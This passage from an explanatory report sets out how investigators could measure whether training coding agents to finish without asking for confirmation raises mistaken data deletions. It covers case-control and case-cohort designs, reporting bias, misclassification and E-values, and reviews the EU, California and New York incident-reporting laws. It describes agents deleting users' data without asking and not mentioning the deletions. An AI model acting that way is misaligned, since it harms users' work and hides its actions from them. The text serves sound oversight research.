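Over the six months, people run 12 million sessions, half of them on models with the feature. The investigators look for deletions by searching the platform's records of requests to restore a backup, whether or not anyone complained in public, much as the RotaShield researchers searched hospital records. Reviewers who don't know which model was running check each possible case and confirm 120.

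| Design | Data needed | What it estimates | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | Model version for all 12 million sessions | Both harm rates and the rate ratio | Confounding, for example because models with the feature get riskier tasks |
| Case-cohort sample | Model version for the cases and for a random sample of all sessions | The rate ratio, and both harm rates if the sampling fraction is known | Changes during the period, if the analysis ignores dates |
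| Case-control sample drawn over time | Model version for the cases and for a few sessions from the same time as each case | The rate ratio | Controls that don't represent the use that produced the cases |
| Reports only | Published incidents and the models involved | How the feature's share differs between kinds of harm | Unequal reporting and unknown use |

Confounding and unequal detection of deletions can bias all four designs, but counting all sessions removes any error from choosing controls. There are 72 deletions in 6 million sessions with the feature (1.2 per 100,000) and 48 in 6 million without it (0.8 per 100,000). The rate ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.16.

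A case-cohort study compares all the cases with a random sample of the whole source population, chosen regardless of whether any harm followed. If the platform saves a random one in every 25,000 sessions as they start, it will have about 480 by the end of June. About 240 of them will have the feature, representing 6 million sessions, so the investigators can calculate the harm rates as well as their ratio. They can also reuse the 480 sessions to study a different harm, such as leaked passwords.

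Saving the sample in advance also keeps it available after the platform's logs expire. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If a user discovers a deletion after six weeks, the logs of other sessions from that day may be gone. The platform would also have to keep a record of which model ran in every session, or it could not classify the late case. The study has to exclude customers whose sessions leave no record from both the cases and the controls.

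To draw a case-control sample over time, the investigators choose, say, four control sessions for each deletion as it comes to light. They should choose from sessions that started in the same hour as the case, not from sessions running at the moment of the deletion. Agents with the feature don't wait for answers, so their sessions might last 20 minutes instead of 30. These would then make up only 40% of the sessions running at any moment, although they are half of all sessions. Sampling from running sessions would give an odds ratio of 2.25, which compares harm per hour of running time, instead of 1.5, which compares harm per session.

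With reports only, the investigators would still not know the reporting ratio, even if they knew that half of all sessions had the feature.

### What to match on

Matching means choosing controls that resemble the case in some respect other than the feature. An agent asked to tidy up a database has more chances to delete something than one asked to write a new function. If users prefer to give tidying-up tasks to agents that don't interrupt them, the kind of task is a confounder. The investigators can match on it by giving each tidying-up case four controls in which the user also asked for tidying up. They then have to compare each case with its own controls. Matching makes the controls as a group more like the cases, so pooling all the cases and controls would usually pull the odds ratio toward 1.

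The user's request comes before anything the agent does, so the feature can't have changed it within that session. Matching on something the feature does change is a mistake. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm, which helps show why. Suppose every model chooses a mistaken deletion in 2 of every 100,000 sessions. A quarter of these deletions are carried out if the agent asks first, and three quarters if it doesn't. Models with the feature ask in 30% of sessions, and the others ask in 70%.

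| | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks first | 9 deletions in 1.8 million sessions | 21 in 4.2 million |
| Agent doesn't ask | 63 in 4.2 million | 27 in 1.8 million |
| All sessions | 72 in 6 million | 48 in 6 million |

The deletion rate is 0.5 per 100,000 when agents ask and 1.5 per 100,000 when they don't, with or without the feature. Investigators who match cases to controls on whether the agent asked will therefore find an odds ratio of 1. But the feature causes 24 of the 72 deletions by making agents ask less often, and the matching removes that difference.

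Permissions are harder to classify. If a company decided what agents may delete before it chose a model, permissions may be a confounder, and matching on them makes sense. If users gave an agent broader permissions because it worked smoothly without interruptions, the permissions are a consequence of the feature, and the investigators should not match on them.

Matching on the user's employer can also waste data. If a company uses only one model, a case from that company and all its controls will have the same value for the feature, so they add nothing to the comparison.

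### The odds ratio and its interval

The worked result uses 480 control sessions, which could come from the case-cohort sample or from four controls per case:

| | With the feature | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions (cases) | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Control sessions | 240 | 240 | 480 |

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{72/48}{240/240} = 1.5$$

The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/72 + 1/48 + 1/240 + 1/240), or about 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.00 to 2.25. This simple calculation assumes that the feature's share of use stayed at half throughout the period and that the investigators did not match on anything else.

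As in the chatbot example, narrowing the interval would take more cases, because adding to the 480 controls would hardly help. If the true ratio is 1.5, a study with 120 cases has about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes 1. An 80% chance would take about 250 cases, so investigators who expect an effect of this size should plan to collect cases over a longer period or from a second platform.

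The interval from 1.00 to 2.25 is too narrow because it does not account for clustering by model. Suppose each of the eight models runs an eighth of the sessions. Seven cause 12 deletions each, and the eighth, which has the feature, causes 36. The totals are still 72 and 48, but without the eighth model, the rate is 0.8 per 100,000 in both groups and the ratio is 1. The investigators should therefore publish the result for each model and repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn.

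### Estimating the deletions nobody found

Users don't ask for a backup after every deletion. If they ask more often when the agent had the feature, perhaps because a deletion without warning is more alarming, the odds ratio will be too high. The investigators can estimate the reporting ratio by capture-recapture, which vaccine researchers used to estimate how many cases VAERS had missed. This requires a second list of deletions, such as complaints to customer support.

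| | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore requests (the study's cases) | 72 | 48 |
| Complaints | 60 | 50 |
| On both lists | 30 | 20 |
| Estimated share found through restore requests | 50% (30/60) | 40% (20/50) |
| Estimated deletions in total | 144 (72/0.5) | 120 (48/0.4) |

The reporting ratio is 50/40, or 1.25. Dividing the odds ratio of 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, the same as the ratio of the two estimated totals, 144 and 120. If 1.25 were exactly right, the interval around 1.2 would be 0.80 to 1.80. Allowing for chance variation in the overlap between the lists widens it to 0.77 to 1.87.

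The two lists may overlap too much, because someone who loses a month's work will probably both ask for a backup and complain. The estimated totals would then be too low. If they are too low by the same percentage with and without the feature, their ratio is still right.

Deletions that nobody notices are a worse problem, because they appear on neither list. Suppose users miss half of the deletions by agents with the feature, because those agents don't mention them, but only a quarter of the deletions by other agents. The true totals would be 288 and 160, and the rate ratio would be 1.8 instead of 1.2. To check this, the platform could compare files before and after a random sample of sessions and ask users about any that disappeared. Since deletions are rare, the sample would have to be very large, but software could do most of the comparing.

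Other industries collect enough reports through separate channels to allow such comparisons. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the regulator's air traffic organization supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Capture-recapture needs these duplicates, so a database that merges them should record where each report came from.

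### Sessions assigned to the wrong model

A product name may cover several model versions, so the investigators will misidentify some models. Suppose they classify the feature correctly in 90% of sessions, whether or not the session has the feature and whether it is a case or a control. If a share *p* of the cases really has the feature, the share they observe is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.6$$

which gives *p* = 0.625, or 75 of the 120 cases. Among the controls the errors cancel, and the true share is still half. The corrected odds ratio is 75/45, or 1.67. Equal errors had pulled the ratio toward 1.

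This correction does not make the evidence stronger. The uncertainty grows as well, and the interval becomes 0.99 to 2.80.

Classification errors that differ between cases and controls can raise or lower the odds ratio. Suppose the investigators classify every case correctly, but an out-of-date product list misses the feature in 20% of the controls that have it. Then 300 of the 480 controls actually have the feature, instead of the 240 recorded. The corrected odds among controls are 300/180, and the odds ratio falls to 0.90.

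| Correction | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 to 2.25 |
| Reporting ratio of exactly 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 to 1.80 |
| 10% of models misidentified, equally among cases and controls | 1.67 | 0.99 to 2.80 |
| Both of the above | 1.33 | 0.79 to 2.24 |
| Feature missed in 20% of the controls that have it | 0.90 | 0.58 to 1.39 |

These intervals do not account for clustering by model or for uncertainty in the error rates. The estimates range from 0.90 to 1.67, so identifying the models correctly matters as much here as collecting more cases. The investigators could check a random sample of cases and controls against the developers' records to measure the error rate in each group.

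### How strong a confounder would have to be

The investigators can adjust for the kind of task because they recorded it, but not for confounders they never measured. The *E-value* is the minimum strength that an unmeasured confounder would need in order to explain a result completely. For a ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

For 1.5 this gives 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. The true ratio could be 1 if a confounder were 2.37 times as common in sessions with the feature and also multiplied the deletion rate by 2.37. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, an odds ratio can replace the risk ratio in this formula if fewer than 15% of people have the outcome, and here it occurs in one session in 100,000.

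To judge whether 2.37 is large, the investigators need to think of actual confounders. For example, agents working on a live database might cause ten times as many deletions as agents working on a copy. If 20% of sessions with the feature involve a live database and 10% of the others do, the ratio would be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8}{0.1 \times 10 + 0.9} = \frac{2.8}{1.9} = 1.47$$

even if the feature had no effect. That would explain almost the whole result, and it is quite plausible that people who run busy databases prefer an agent that doesn't wait for them.

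Confounding can also hide harm. Srivastava and Sah point out that highly automated systems may get more rigorous testing, which would make automation look safer than it is. These systems may also handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual situations, which would make automation look more dangerous than it is.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends giving an E-value for the confidence interval too, naming specific confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured factors. The interval in the example includes 1, so its E-value is 1, and the data are compatible with no effect even without confounding. The ratio corrected for reporting, 1.2, has an E-value of only 1.69.

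Critics doubt that the E-value is worth calculating. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* argues that it adds no information because it rises almost in a straight line with the estimate, and that there is no general rule for how small is too small. *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* (2021) defends the measure. Its title refers to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's older result that a confounder can't fully explain a ratio of 1.5 unless it is at least 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other.

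The critics are right that 2.37 adds no information to 1.5. It also does not account for reporting, misidentified models or clustering. The calculation for live databases is more useful, because readers can dispute the 10, the 20% and the 10% separately, and the platform can look them up.

### Outcomes the feature should not affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the feature can't plausibly change but that shares the study's other sources of bias. If the feature seems to affect it, something is wrong with the comparison. For coding agents, a good candidate is data lost when a disk fails. Training can't make a disk fail, but users who lose data this way ask for a backup through the same form.

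Suppose the platform receives 180 restore requests after disk failures, 100 from sessions with the feature and 80 from sessions without it. The odds that a session has the feature are 100/80 = 1.25 among these requests and 1 among the control sessions, so the odds ratio is 1.25 when it should be 1. Perhaps users of models with the feature are quicker to ask for a backup, or keep more valuable data on the platform.

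If the bias affects deletions by agents equally, dividing by 1.25 corrects for it and gives 1.2, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.92. This amounts to a case-only comparison that uses disk failures as the yardstick harm.

However, some biases affect deletions but not disk failures. News stories about agents that delete data may prompt people to report those deletions but not failed disks. People who let agents work on live databases also have a higher risk of deletion but not necessarily of disk failure. An odds ratio of 1 for disk failures would therefore be evidence against bias from how readily users ask for backups, but not against bias from publicity or the choice of tasks.

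Another check is to compare deletion rates from before anyone used models with the feature. Suppose some customers adopted those models in January 2027. If they already had 1.5 times as many deletions per session as other customers in 2026, the feature can't have caused that difference.

### Records that companies would have to share

The study depends on a few records, most of which contain no conversations:

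- For every session, the start time, the exact model version, the kind of task, the permissions in force at the start, and a code in place of the user's name.
- For every model version, its dates of use, whether its developer rewarded finishing without confirmation, and what else changed in the same update.
- For every possible deletion, the restore request or complaint, with enough detail to match the two lists and to confirm what happened.

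*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends much of this for investigating single incidents. It recommends that every report name the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a change log of the training data, feedback and learning methods behind each new version. A study also needs this information for sessions in which nothing went wrong.

If the platform can't share individual sessions, it could share a table of session counts by month, model version and kind of task. The table would replace the control sample, but the investigators could adjust only for the variables in it. Companies may regard such counts as trade secrets, in which case a regulator could hold the table and publish only the rate ratio.

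A developer can't observe what goes wrong with a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. In this study, the platform has the sessions and the restore requests, but only the developers know how they trained the models.

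### What the reporting laws require

As of December 2026, none of the three main AI incident-reporting laws would supply these records.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Would it cover an ordinary deletion by a coding agent? | Probably not | No | No |
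| Do incident reports include the amount of use? | Not in the draft template | No | No |
| Does the law require training details? | Yes, in documentation for regulators | No | No |
| What becomes public about incidents | Enforcement decisions, but not the reports | Yearly anonymous totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymous totals from 2028 |

The EU's reporting rules for high-risk systems are in Article 73 of the AI Act, explained in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement. A general coding agent is not high-risk, though one that controls critical infrastructure might be. The reporting duty starts on December 2, 2027 for these uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Orrick's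 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that even then, the high-risk rules will cover most systems already on the market only if their providers substantially modify them.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. For models that pose a systemic risk, these duties include reporting serious incidents. Serious harm to property counts as a serious incident, so the loss of a company's entire code might qualify, but most of the 120 deletions would not.

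Sidhu and colleagues write that the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems has fields for the product's software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. The version would help to classify cases, but the template has no field for the number of sessions run on it. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and data. This documentation should mention any reward for not asking, but outside researchers have no right to see it.

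A regulator could go further. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can order companies to retain data and give it access to these systems, and it can appoint outside experts. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so researchers would probably need to be appointed as experts in a compliance case. By September 2, 2027, the Commission must also publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release, in which it could ask how much each system is used.

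California's SB 53 covers a much narrower set of events. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after a loss of control, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that wipes a customer's database by mistake would count only if the damage were enormous and the agent had also done something like escape its user's control.

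The California reporting form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it does not have to include the model version. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. This report gives the model's intended uses and its release date, which would help investigators date a change, but the law does not require it to describe the training or the amount of use.

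New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its usual deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's, but getting reports of the same events sooner doesn't help a study of deletions. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of an incident and the same four items as California's law, and a similar exemption from disclosure. The two states require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

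Matias and Zhang warn that the New York law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. If companies that use the feature respond to that incentive more than others do, the reporting ratio will fall below 1 and the feature will look safer than it is. To study a training feature, each report would also need to state the exact model version, and the regulator would need monthly session counts for every version, including those with no incidents.
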